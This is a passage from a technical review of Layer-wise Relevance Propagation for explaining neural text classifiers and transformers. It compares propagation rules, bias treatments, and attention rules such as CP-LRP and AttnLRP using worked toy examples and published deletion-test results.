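$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

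The left-hand equation means that a neuron passes on exactly the relevance it has, and the right-hand equation means that its relevance is the sum of the messages it receives. Together they keep the total relevance the same in every layer, so the relevances of the inputs add up to the score. This property is called conservation.

An explanation can satisfy conservation and still not make sense. In the toy classifier's output layer, filter A adds 2 to the score and filter B subtracts 4, for a total of −2. Dividing −2 in proportion to the sizes 2 and 4 gives −0.67 for A and −1.33 for B. These add up to −2, but A now counts as evidence for a bad review even though it raised the score. Bach and colleagues use a similar example and point out that many different solutions satisfy the constraints by which they define LRP.

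The usual rules therefore take the sign of each contribution into account. If $x_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight that connects it to neuron $j$, its contribution is $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$. The sum that enters neuron $j$ is $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$, where $b_j$ is the bias. The basic rule is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

For the toy output layer, this gives A a relevance of 2/(−2) × (−2) = 2 and B a relevance of −4/(−2) × (−2) = −4. A neuron's relevance passes unchanged through the ReLU to its input sum, so the ReLU needs no separate rule.

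*Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* (2020) objects that a negative sum reverses the signs of the shares, as it does here, where A's share is −1 and B's is 2. It proposes dividing by the sum of the absolute values instead, which gives 1/3 and −2/3. But multiplying the original shares by the negative score restores their signs, so the reversal matters only if someone reads the shares without the score. The proposed shares also don't add up to 1, so conservation no longer holds.

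### The ε-rule, the β-rule and max pooling

The basic rule can produce enormous values if $z_j$ is close to zero. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, give a compact form of the two alternatives that Bach and colleagues proposed. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_j$:

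$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

The constant absorbs a little of the relevance, and a very large one absorbs nearly all of it.

The β-rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. If $s_{ij}^+$ is neuron $i$'s share of all the positive contributions to neuron $j$, and $s_{ij}^-$ its share of all the negative ones,

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = (1+\beta)\, s_{ij}^+ R_j - \beta\, s_{ij}^- R_j$$

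When β = 0, only the positive contributions receive relevance, and a higher β gives more weight to the negative ones. Bach and colleagues write the same rule with two factors, α and β, that sum to 1, so β = 1 in Binder and colleagues' notation corresponds to α = 2 and β = −1 in the original notation.

The β-rule works best on a positive score. The toy classifier's score for a bad review is $-f = 2$, to which B contributes 4 and A contributes −2. With β = 0, the rule assigns all of the 2 to B, which divides it equally between "not" and "good". This reasonably explains why the review counts as bad, although it leaves out A's opposing evidence. The same rule applied directly to $f = -2$ would assign all the relevance to A, giving −2 to "good" and nothing to "not".

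For max pooling, Arras and colleagues use a winner-take-all rule, which assigns all of a filter's relevance to the n-gram that produced the filter's maximum. A word's relevance is then the sum of the relevances of its vector's components, as for other attributions.

### What to do with the bias

Filter B receives 2 from "not", 2 from "good" and −2 from its bias, which add up to 2. Its relevance is −4, so the basic rule gives −4 to each of the two words and +4 to the bias. Since "good" also gets 2 from filter A, the final relevances are −4 for "not", −2 for "good", 0 for "film" and +4 for the bias.

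The three word scores are the same as for gradient times input, and this is no coincidence. Let $g_j = R_j / x_j$ be a neuron's relevance per unit of output. For an active ReLU, $x_j = z_j$, so the basic rule becomes

$$R_i = x_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, g_j, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad g_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, g_j$$

Backpropagation computes gradients with this same formula, and both calculations start from 1 at the output. Winner-take-all pooling also sends relevance along the same path as the gradient. In a ReLU network, the basic LRP rule gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient, although the procedure itself does not use gradients, as Binder and colleagues stress.

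In their work on convolutional text classifiers, Arras and colleagues avoid the separate entry for the bias by spreading it equally over a neuron's $n$ inputs:

$$z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij} + \frac{b_j}{n}$$

Filter B has four inputs, two components for each of its two words, so each input takes −0.5 of the bias. The contributions of "not" and "good" each fall from 2 to 1, so each word gets half of B's relevance of −4. The result is −2 for "not", 0 for "good" and 0 for "film".

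For the same network and prediction, one heatmap shows "good" as evidence for a bad review and the other shows it as neutral. The bias of −2 works as a threshold that neither word can pass alone. If the bias stays separate, the heatmap attributes the filter's whole output to each word and leaves out the correction of +4. If the words share the bias, they share the correction too. Both versions add up to −2, so conservation can't be used to decide which is right.

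There is also a third option, which is to leave the bias out of $z_j$, as in the formula that Binder and colleagues give. The inputs then share it in proportion to their contributions. For "not good film" the result is again −2, 0 and 0, but only because "not" and "good" contribute equally to filter B. With "fine", whose vector is (1, 0), in place of "good", the score is −1 and the three versions differ:

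| Treatment of the bias | not | fine | film | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept apart | −4 | −1 | 0 | +4 |
| Spread equally | −2 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Left out of the division | −1.33 | 0.33 | 0 | – |

The last row is also what DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give with zero vectors as the reference.

The problem does not arise if relevance is assigned to n-grams and not divided further among their words. *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* adds up the relevance of all the filters that selected the same n-gram. In the toy sentence, "not good" gets 2 − 4 = −2 and "good film" gets 0. The filters' biases are then assigned to the n-gram as a whole, but the reader no longer learns how much each word mattered.

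Another solution is to train a network without biases. Schwarzenberg, Hübner and colleagues (2019), in *Layerwise Relevance Visualization in Convolutional Text Graph Classifiers*, did this for a network that sorts sentences from medical abstracts by their role, such as method or result. The network combines the vectors of grammatically connected words in two successive layers. With the equivalent of β = 0 in the hidden layers, they could show how relevance moved between words from layer to layer, which isn't visible in a single heatmap over the input. Performance fell much faster when they deleted the most relevant connections between words first. But they had to adapt the network to the explanation method, and the explanations leave out evidence against the prediction.

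### The toy results together

These are the results of all the methods for "not good film", whose score is −2:

| Method | not | good | film | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | 4 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Gradient, squared norm | 16 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Gradient times input | −4 | −2 | 0 | −6 |
| Leave-one-out, zero vectors | −4 | −2.5 | 0 | −6.5 |
| LIME, all copies weighted equally | −2 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −2 |
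| Shapley values | −2 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients, "film" as reference | −2.29 | −0.21 | 0 | −2.5 |
| DeepLIFT, zero reference | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| LRP, bias kept apart | −4 | −2 | 0 | −6, and +4 for the bias |
| LRP, bias spread equally | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| LRP, β = 0, for the bad-review score of 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Every method except the β-rule makes "not" the most important word, and none gives "film" more than a small score. The methods differ mainly in their scores for "good", which raises the prediction score through filter A and lowers it through filter B.

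### LRP on newsgroup posts

Arras and colleagues were the first to apply LRP to text. They used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts on 20 topics, with 11,314 posts for training and 7,532 for testing. Their network followed Kim's design, with 800 filters of two words each and fixed word2vec vectors. It was 80.19% accurate.

*What is Relevant in a Text Document?* compares the network with a linear classifier that ignores word order and has one weight per topic for each of 70,631 words. To score a post, the classifier multiplies each word's weight by a measure of the word's frequency and adds up the results. Its accuracy was 80.10%, which the network's extra complexity hardly improved. A linear score is easy to divide among the words, since each word's relevance is its weight times its frequency measure, plus an equal share of the bias. Sensitivity, by contrast, would depend only on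 the weight, as *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) points out.

The main test was word deletion on the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words. Arras and colleagues ranked the words of each post once, then set up to 50 of their vectors to zero, one after another, and measured accuracy. They did this in three ways:

- In posts that the network had classified correctly, they deleted the words most relevant to the correct topic first. Accuracy fell fastest with LRP, more slowly with squared gradients, and slowest with random deletion.
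- In misclassified posts, they first deleted the words with the lowest relevance for the correct topic. With LRP these are the words that oppose it, and accuracy rose the most. Squared gradients did worse than random deletion.
- In misclassified posts, they first deleted the words most relevant to the wrongly predicted topic. LRP again raised accuracy the most.

Squared gradients predictably failed the second test, because their lowest scores mark words that hardly affect the result, not words that are evidence against the topic.

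This is good evidence that LRP finds influential words better than squared gradients do, but weaker evidence for LRP itself. Arras and colleagues did not test gradient times input, which would have differed from their version of LRP only in the treatment of biases and the small stabilising constant. The gain may therefore come simply from multiplying by the input. Setting a vector to zero also suits methods that multiply by the input, because gradient times input estimates the effect of exactly that change.

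The two methods ranked the same word as most important in 81.9% of 1,165 posts about space, medicine and computer graphics, but their top four words were the same in only 4.0% of posts.

Deleting words reduced accuracy more steeply for networks with filters of two or three words than for one with single-word filters, although all three were about equally accurate on complete posts. Arras and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the wider filters respond to phrases, since deleting one word also damages the phrases containing it.

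### Unseen words and the name "henry"

To see what the classifiers had learned about each topic, Arras and colleagues collected the words with the highest relevance anywhere in the test posts. The network's top words were "spacecraft" (11.0) and "orbit" (10.8) for space, and "symptoms" (7.3) and "treatments" (6.6) for medicine. Some of its top words never occurred in the training posts. In one post about space, for example, the unseen word "weightlessness" received relevance because word2vec had given it a vector similar to those of related words. The linear classifier has no weights for unseen words, so "weightlessness" did not affect its predictions.

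The linear classifier's top 20 words for space included the names "pat", "henry" and "nicho". Of the 201 occurrences of "henry" in the training posts, 79.1% were in posts about space, and "nicho" occurred in only nine posts, all about space. These names are shortcuts, cues that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the topic. The top 20 for medicine included the pronoun "she" because it occurred 18 times in a single test post.

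The classifier is at fault for the names, since the explanation is almost exact. A linear score is already a sum over words, so the relevance of "henry" is exact apart from its tiny share of the bias. Two equally accurate classifiers produced these very different lists, which is a good argument for looking at more than accuracy. Arras and colleagues conclude that the network is less affected by accidents of word frequency, but they describe this as a subjective judgement based on a few topics.

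### The explanatory power index

Word deletion can't show which of the two classifiers is easier to explain, because removing a word changes their inputs in different ways. Arras and colleagues therefore proposed an explanatory power index. It begins by condensing each post into a summary vector, in which the relevance scores serve as weights. For the network, component $i$ of this vector is

$$d_i = \sum_t R_{i,t}\, x_{i,t}$$

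where $x_{i,t}$ is component $i$ of the word at position $t$, and $R_{i,t}$ is its relevance for the predicted topic. For the linear classifier, the summary simply lists the relevance of every word in the vocabulary. A separate program then assigns half of the posts to topics by finding the most similar summary vectors in the other half and taking a vote among their true topics. The index is the program's accuracy, averaged over ten random splits, with the number of neighbours that works best.

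The network's index was 0.8076 and the linear classifier's was 0.7978, a difference that is significant only at the 0.10 level. This small lead depends on how the summary is built. If each word's relevance is summed into a single number before it is used to weight the word's vector, the network's index drops to 0.7847, below the linear classifier's. Weighting the components by squared gradients instead of LRP gives 0.7993, while an unweighted sum of the word vectors gives only 0.6208.

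The index does not measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation agrees with what the model computes, because the calculation doesn't test whether the network relied on the highlighted words. The explanations are also computed for the predicted topic, so the prediction can leak into the summary vectors. Suppose a method gave every post with the same predicted topic the same summary vector, regardless of how the network reached its prediction. The vote among neighbours would then mostly return the predicted topic, and the index would be about 0.80, the network's own accuracy. A high index therefore shows that the weighted words are useful for sorting posts by topic, which can be true even if the explanation is wrong.

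### Removing components instead of words

Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model*, object to word deletion because removing a word also changes the n-grams it belongs to. They removed features inside the network instead. One test covered short Yelp reviews, at most 22 words long, and a convolutional classifier with filters of three, four and five words. For each review, Xiong and colleagues added up the relevance of each embedding column, meaning one component of the word vectors across all the words. They then set the most relevant columns to zero and measured accuracy:

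| Reviews | Columns removed | Random | Gradient | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 50 | 99.5 | 98 | 44.5 |
| Positive | 100 | 96.3 | 97.9 | 6.7 |
| Positive | 150 | 92.7 | 96.4 | 2.1 |
| Negative | 50 | 99.05 | 98.40 | 99.05 |
| Negative | 100 | 96.6 | 98.85 | 97.7 |
| Negative | 150 | 92.35 | 98.05 | 95.65 |

On positive reviews, LRP found columns that the classifier needed. On negative reviews, removing the columns that LRP ranked highest did no more damage than removing random ones, and it did less when 150 columns were removed. Xiong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that LRP is better at finding relevant features, without discussing the results on negative reviews.

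A likely explanation is that the classifier predicts "negative" whenever evidence is missing, so removing the evidence changes its prediction for positive reviews but not for negative ones. Xiong and colleagues did not test this, but a second dataset, a bank's reports on its customers, shows the same imbalance. Removing 150 columns chosen by LRP reduced accuracy to 6.02% on low-risk customers but only to 89% on high-risk ones. If this explanation is right, this kind of test can reveal good attributions for only one class, and an average over both classes would be misleading.

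LRP's advantage was also much smaller when Xiong and colleagues removed whole filters from the Yelp classifier. After they removed the seven filters ranked most relevant, accuracy was 59.7% with LRP's ranking and 63% with the gradient ranking. Removing seven filters at random left accuracy at 99.3%.

Their most useful result may be about comparing classes. In 415 customer complaints about bank accounts, they removed the 150 columns with the highest relevance for the correct class, and the classifier assigned 37 complaints to credit reporting. When they instead chose the columns by the difference in relevance between bank accounts and credit reporting, the number rose to 100. The difference between two attributions can therefore help explain why a classifier assigned a text to one class rather than another.

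### Recurrent networks

The rules so far cover neurons that add up weighted inputs, but an LSTM's gates multiply another neuron's output by a value between 0 and 1. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) give all the relevance of the product to the neuron that carries the information and none to the gate. They reason that the gate has already affected how much relevance the product receives by determining the product's size. Normalisation and attention layers also multiply or divide values from the network, and need their own rules.

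Arras and colleagues tested the rule on the two-way LSTM that Li and colleagues had studied with gradients. They deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 film-review sentences, and LRP again did better than squared gradients and random deletion. The heatmaps show that the relevance of a negation depends on what follows it. In explanations of the class "very negative", "n't" counted against the class in "do n't waste your money" but for it before "worth".

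This time, keeping the bias separate gave slightly better results in the deletion tests than spreading it, so Arras and colleagues made that their standard version, though they had chosen to spread the bias for the convolutional network. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) also keeps the bias separate. The difference was small and measured on only one network, so there is little reason to prefer either version in general.

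### Small denominators

Dividing by a number close to zero can make relevances far larger than the score. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 2 and −1.99 from its two inputs and has a bias of 1, so its output is 1.01. Suppose its relevance is also 1.01. If the rule leaves the bias out of the denominator, the denominator is 0.01, and the inputs get relevances of 202 and about −201. These still add up to 1.01, so checking for conservation would not reveal the problem. If the denominator includes the bias, the inputs get 2 and −1.99, and the bias gets 1.

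This explosion can't happen in a ReLU network that uses the basic rule throughout, with the bias in the denominator, because a neuron with a small sum has a correspondingly small relevance. Leaving the biases out of the division or mixing several rules creates the risk. The ε-rule reduces it, but a constant of 0.01 would only halve the values in this example.

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, remove the division by the sum altogether. They divide by the number of inputs $M_j$ instead:

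$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{M_j}\, R_j$$

After adding up the messages, they rescale the sum to account for the size of the layer. The method has no constant to tune, and Nyiri and Gibaru state that it conserves relevance up to a factor. However, this factor differs between neurons. The messages from neuron $j$ add up to $R_j$ times the average contribution of its inputs, so neurons with large inputs gain relevance relative to others. In the toy classifier, the inputs contribute 2 to filter A and 4 to filter B before the bias, so B's relevance is multiplied by a factor twice as large as A's.

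Nyiri and Gibaru tested the method only on images. They kept the most relevant pixels, blacked out the rest, and measured how often the network still recognised the picture. For handwritten digits, keeping the 5% of pixels with the highest absolute relevance gave more than 98% accuracy on every digit. With pixels ranked by signed relevance, the older rules also passed 95% quickly, so the main evidence for the new rule is that it produces cleaner pictures.

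## Passing relevance through normalisation and attention layers

LRP's original rules share out a neuron's relevance according to what each input adds to a sum, but some layers multiply or divide their inputs instead. A normalisation layer divides each value by a measure of the size of the surrounding values, and an attention layer multiplies vectors by weights it computes from the same text. When a neuron multiplies 2 by 3, neither input adds an identifiable part of the 6, so it is unclear how to share out the neuron's relevance.

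### Local renormalisation

Binder and colleagues worked on this problem for local renormalisation, which was common in image networks at the time. Such a layer weakens a neuron when its neighbours are strongly active. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the activations of neuron $k$ and its neighbours, the layer's output for neuron $k$ is

$$y_k = \frac{x_k}{\left(1 + b \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^2\right)^c}$$

where $b$ and $c$ are fixed constants. The simplest approach is to treat the denominator as a constant too. All the relevance then passes straight to neuron $k$, and the neighbours get none, although they reduced the output.

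To give the neighbours a share, Binder and colleagues used a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its value and slopes at a single reference point $\tilde x$:

$$g(x) \approx g(\tilde x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}(\tilde x)\,(x_i - \tilde x_i)$$

Each term in the sum belongs to one input, so it can serve as that input's contribution. Dividing the contributions by their total gives shares that add up to 1, as conservation requires.

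The result depends on the reference point. One candidate is the input $z_2$, in which only neuron $k$ is active and its neighbours are at zero. The other is the actual input, $z_1$. The slope of the output with respect to a neighbour $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_j} = -2bc\,\frac{x_k x_j}{\left(1 + b \sum_i x_i^2\right)^{c+1}}$$

At $z_2$ this slope is zero because $x_j$ is zero, so an expansion around $z_2$ gives the neighbours nothing. Binder and colleagues therefore took the slopes at the actual input, used them to estimate the output at $z_2$, and rearranged the result:

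$$y_k(z_1) \approx \frac{x_k}{(1 + b x_k^2)^c} \;-\; 2bc \sum_{j \neq k} \frac{x_k x_j^2}{\left(1 + b \sum_i x_i^2\right)^{c+1}}$$

The first term is what neuron $k$ would output if its neighbours were inactive, and it counts as that neuron's own contribution. Each neighbour gets a term of the opposite sign, which grows with the square of the neighbour's activation.

Suppose neuron $k$ has an activation of 2, its only neighbour has an activation of 1, $b$ is 0.1 and $c$ is 1. The first term is 2/1.4 ≈ 1.429 and the neighbour's term is −0.4/1.5² ≈ −0.178. They add up to 1.251, so neuron $k$'s share is 1.14 and the neighbour's is −0.14.

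The actual output is 2/1.5 ≈ 1.333, so the neighbour lowered it by only 0.095. The expansion almost doubles this effect, and rescaling the shares to sum to 1 does not correct the overestimate. Shares based on the actual reduction would be 1.07 and −0.07.

### Tests of the Taylor rule

Binder and colleagues compared the two treatments with a deletion test, replacing pixels with random colours. They measured the area under the curve of the class score, so lower values are better. On 5,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object, the Taylor rule did slightly better with both of the usual rules for the other layers:

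| Rule for other layers | Denominator constant | Taylor rule |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 | 37.10 | 35.47 |
| β = 1 | 56.13 | 53.82 |

They also used 5,000 images each from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and MIT Places, a collection of scenes. This table shows how much the Taylor rule changed the area, with negative numbers for improvements:

| Images | ε = 1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 100 | β = 1 | β = 0 |
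|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −35.84 | −26.84 | +8.47 | +0.29 | +1.98 |
| MIT Places | −33.13 | −24.59 | +5.34 | −0.39 | −1.06 |

The new method does much better than the original for the two small values of ε, but worse for ε = 100. Binder and colleagues suggest that a large ε smooths out small contributions, which would include most of what the neighbours receive. With the β-rule, there is little difference between the methods. Their conclusion that the new method clearly outperforms the original therefore holds only for some settings, including those with the best scores.

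The choice of rule for the other layers mattered at least as much. The β-rule's smooth heatmaps scored worst on both collections, and β = 0 was about 50 points worse than β = 1. Smooth heatmaps are easier to read, but these results are no reason to trust them more. The test may somewhat favour grainy heatmaps, since replacing scattered pixels adds noise to the whole picture.

### Batch normalisation and equivalent networks

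Batch normalisation, which became more common than local renormalisation, needs no expansion. It subtracts a mean $\mu$ from each value, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies two learned constants, $\gamma$ and $\delta$:

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \delta$$

During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the current batch of examples. Afterwards they are fixed, so the trained layer only rescales and shifts its input. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues, 2020) merges this layer with the weighted sum before or after it. If the sum comes first and has weights $w$ and bias $b$, the merged layer has weights $\gamma w/\sigma$ and bias $\delta + \gamma(b - \mu)/\sigma$. The ordinary LRP rules then apply to the merged layer.

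Merging can give a considerably different explanation from passing the relevance through the normalisation layer unchanged. Suppose an activation of 2 enters a normalisation layer with a mean of 3, a standard deviation of 1, a learned scale of 1 and a learned shift of 0. The next neuron receives −1 and multiplies it by a weight $w$. If the relevance passes through unchanged, the activation's contribution is $-w$. In the merged network, which computes the same function, the contribution is $2w$, with the opposite sign, and the remaining $-3w$ belongs to the bias.

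Guillemot and colleagues judged their heatmaps only by eye, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Merging improved the heatmaps for convolutional networks but not for fully connected ones. When the fully connected networks used batch normalisation, every method produced heatmaps that highlighted the centre of every image, even though one of these networks classified 97.4% of the digits correctly.

The two different explanations of one function violate implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same explanation. Gradients and integrated gradients satisfy it, but LRP uses intermediate values, which can differ even when the results are the same. For batch normalisation, a practical remedy is to merge the layers before explaining the network, so that equivalent networks take the same form, but transformers are harder to deal with.

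### Constant weights in transformers

Transformers use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and variance from the very vector that it normalises:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \epsilon}}$$

Since the divisor changes with every input, it cannot be merged into fixed weights. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, showed that gradient times input almost completely fails here. The vector (3, 1) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so it becomes (1, −1). Doubling it to (6, 2) gives the same result. Because the output does not respond to the vector's length, the products of gradient and input cancel. The fraction of the relevance that survives is

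$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \epsilon}$$

With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of one millionth, about one millionth of the relevance survives. In the local renormalisation example, a third would survive because the denominator includes the constant 1.

Attention also breaks conservation, because a word's vector both supplies the value that the layer passes on and helps determine the attention weights. Gradient times input includes both effects, and their sum need not equal the layer's relevance.

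The solution, which later papers call CP-LRP (for conservative propagation), is to treat the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants while explaining a given text. Both layers then become weighted sums. If $p_{ij}$ is the weight that position $j$ gives to the word at position $i$, and $x_i$ is one component of that word's vector, the rule for attention is

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\, p_{i'j}}\, R(y_j)$$

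Marking these quantities as constants and computing gradient times input gives the same result and takes no longer than computing an ordinary gradient. For normalisation, this returns to the simple approach that Binder and colleagues had improved on.

Ali and colleagues started with texts made entirely of "unknown" tokens and restored the original tokens, most relevant first. They measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, so higher values are better:

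| Method | IMDB reviews | SST-2 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 |
| Gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 |
| Constant attention weights only | 0.911 | 0.855 |
| Constant divisor only | 0.935 | 0.907 |
| Both | 0.939 | 0.908 |

Using the normalisation rule and keeping the attention weights constant gave the best result on all nine datasets tested, which included film reviews, tweets, dialogues, digits and molecules. On the two sets of film reviews, almost all of the gain came from the normalisation rule, so those results are weak evidence for keeping the attention weights constant, the part of the method that was later disputed.

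### AttnLRP

If the attention weights are treated as constants, the queries and keys that determine them get no relevance. The explanation then covers the information each word contributed, but not why the model attended to that word. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection and proposes rules that also pass relevance through the weights.

Their rule for a product of $N$ factors gives each factor $1/N$ of the relevance. An attention layer adds up products of weights $A_{ji}$ and values $V_{ip}$ to produce outputs $O_{jp}$. The method first divides the relevance among the products in proportion to their size, as for any sum, and then splits each part equally between the weight and the value:

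$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\, R(O_{jp})$$

The relevance of a value has the same form, with a sum over $j$ instead of $p$. The weights' relevance then has to pass through the softmax. If $z_i$ are the raw attention scores before the softmax and $a_i$ the weights after it, the rule is

$$R(z_i) = z_i \left( R(a_i) - a_i \sum_k R(a_k) \right)$$

This is gradient times input applied to the softmax alone. For layer normalisation, Achtibat and colleagues keep the divisor constant.

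Suppose an attention head attends to the words "dull" and "charming", with values of −4 and 4 and attention weights of 0.25 and 0.75. Its output is −1 + 3 = 2, and its relevance is also 2. CP-LRP gives −1 to the value of "dull" and 3 to the value of "charming". AttnLRP splits each of these amounts equally between the value and its weight, so "dull" gets −0.5 for each and "charming" gets 1.5 for each. If the raw attention scores are 0 and 1.10, the softmax rule gives them relevances of 0 and about 0.82, which then pass to the queries and keys.

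The weights had a total relevance of 1, so about 0.18 is missing. Achtibat and colleagues assign it to a hidden bias, since a softmax produces positive weights even if all its inputs are zero. Earlier methods forced the softmax to conserve relevance, which could give relevance to an input of exactly zero. The next step then divided by that input, with only a tiny constant added to avoid division by zero. In an example about Mount Everest, this produced relevances as large as $10^{15}$, while those of AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4. Because of similar instabilities, Achtibat and colleagues left out of their comparison an early method for carrying relevance through attention layers, from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021).

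The comparison covered several language models. The two middle columns of the table give the area between two deletion curves, one for removing the least relevant tokens first and the other for removing the most relevant first. The last column is the share of questions for which the most relevant token lay in the passage containing the answer:

| Method | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, next word | Mixtral, questions |
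|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 |

AttnLRP's advantage over CP-LRP depends on the network. For Flan-T5, another language model, the share of questions was 0.94 with AttnLRP and 0.91 with CP-LRP. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the much larger gap for Mixtral to its additional layers with products and softmaxes. For image transformers, the difference was small once both methods used the same rule to reduce noise. The question test assumes that the model relies only on the marked answer, which Achtibat and colleagues admit is not entirely accurate.

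### The order of multiplication

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, found that AttnLRP's product rule violates implementation invariance. They multiply three inputs, $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 3$ and $x_3 = 4$, to get 24. A network can multiply the first two numbers first or the last two first:

| Calculation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
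| $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $x_1\,(x_2 x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either order | 24 | 24 | 24 |

In the first row, the rule assigns 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product of $x_1$ and $x_2$, then divides the second 12 between those two inputs. In the second row, $x_1$ gets 12 instead. Both rows compute the same function, so the inputs' effect on the output doesn't justify the difference.

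To test this in a network, You and colleagues built two image classifiers with attention but no softmax, so the queries, keys and values could be multiplied in either order. The two networks had the same weights and gave the same outputs, but the correlation between their AttnLRP attributions was only 0.79. The correlation with leave-one-out was close to zero for both, at 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated gradients gave identical attributions for the two networks, but their correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so satisfying implementation invariance doesn't guarantee agreement with leave-one-out.

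One reply is that the product rule can be applied to all three numbers at once, which gives each of them 8. This removes the ambiguity if someone recognises the whole product. Similarly, You and colleagues suggest treating larger parts of an attention layer as one unit. Another reply is that the softmax in an ordinary transformer prevents this change of order, so the experiment does not directly show that such models are affected.

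However, the softmax has its own ambiguity, because adding the same number to all the raw attention scores leaves the weights unchanged. A network can do this by adding one fixed vector to every key. In the example with "dull" and "charming", raw scores of −1.10 and 0 produce the same weights as 0 and 1.10. But with the shifted scores, the softmax rule gives a relevance of about 0.82 to the score for "dull" and none to the score for "charming". CP-LRP avoids both problems in attention layers because it passes no relevance to the weights.

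### Leave-one-out as a yardstick

You and colleagues also compared the methods on BERT. They measured the correlation of each attribution with leave-one-out, and the gap between removing the least relevant and the most relevant tokens first. Higher values are better for both:

| Method | SST, correlation | SST, deletion gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
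| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does on the single sentences of SST, but the two methods are practically level on the longer IMDB reviews. CP-LRP does worse than AttnLRP on deletion tests only on SST, though You et al. describe the result more generally. They attribute much of the disagreement with leave-one-out to AttnLRP's softmax rule. The rule relies on slopes at the actual input, which can miss the large effect of removing a whole word, especially when the attention weights are nearly equal. Skipping the rule helped most in the middle and later layers.

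The strongest defence of AttnLRP is that leave-one-out is not correct either. In the three-number example, leave-one-out assigns a total of 72 for an output of 24. On IMDB, its token ranking has a deletion gap of 3.14, less than half that of either LRP method. Agreement with leave-one-out therefore doesn't show which method better describes the model as a whole.

A task with a known answer gives a different kind of evidence. In English, the subject of a sentence determines whether its verb is singular or plural. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, collected about 29,000 examples and explained the difference between the model's scores for the two forms of the verb. The table shows how often at least one of the two most relevant tokens belonged to the subject, counting only correct predictions:

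| Model | LRP with constant weights | AttnLRP | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.688 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| BERT large | 0.560 | 0.641 | 0.555 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.592 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.579 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.283 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.275 |

AttnLRP did better on BERT and Llama 3, and constant weights did better on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the model families differ. On BERT base, AttnLRP was no better than the size of the gradient, which is simpler to compute. Two of the researchers also worked on AttnLRP, but the GPT-2 results do not favour it. A model could also predict the right verb form from words other than the subject, so it is not certain that the model relied on the subject, though it probably did.

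CP-LRP is simpler and depends less on how the attention calculation is arranged, but only AttnLRP can explain why a head attended to a word. Neither is clearly the better choice for every transformer, so it is worth trying both on a new model.

### Word positions

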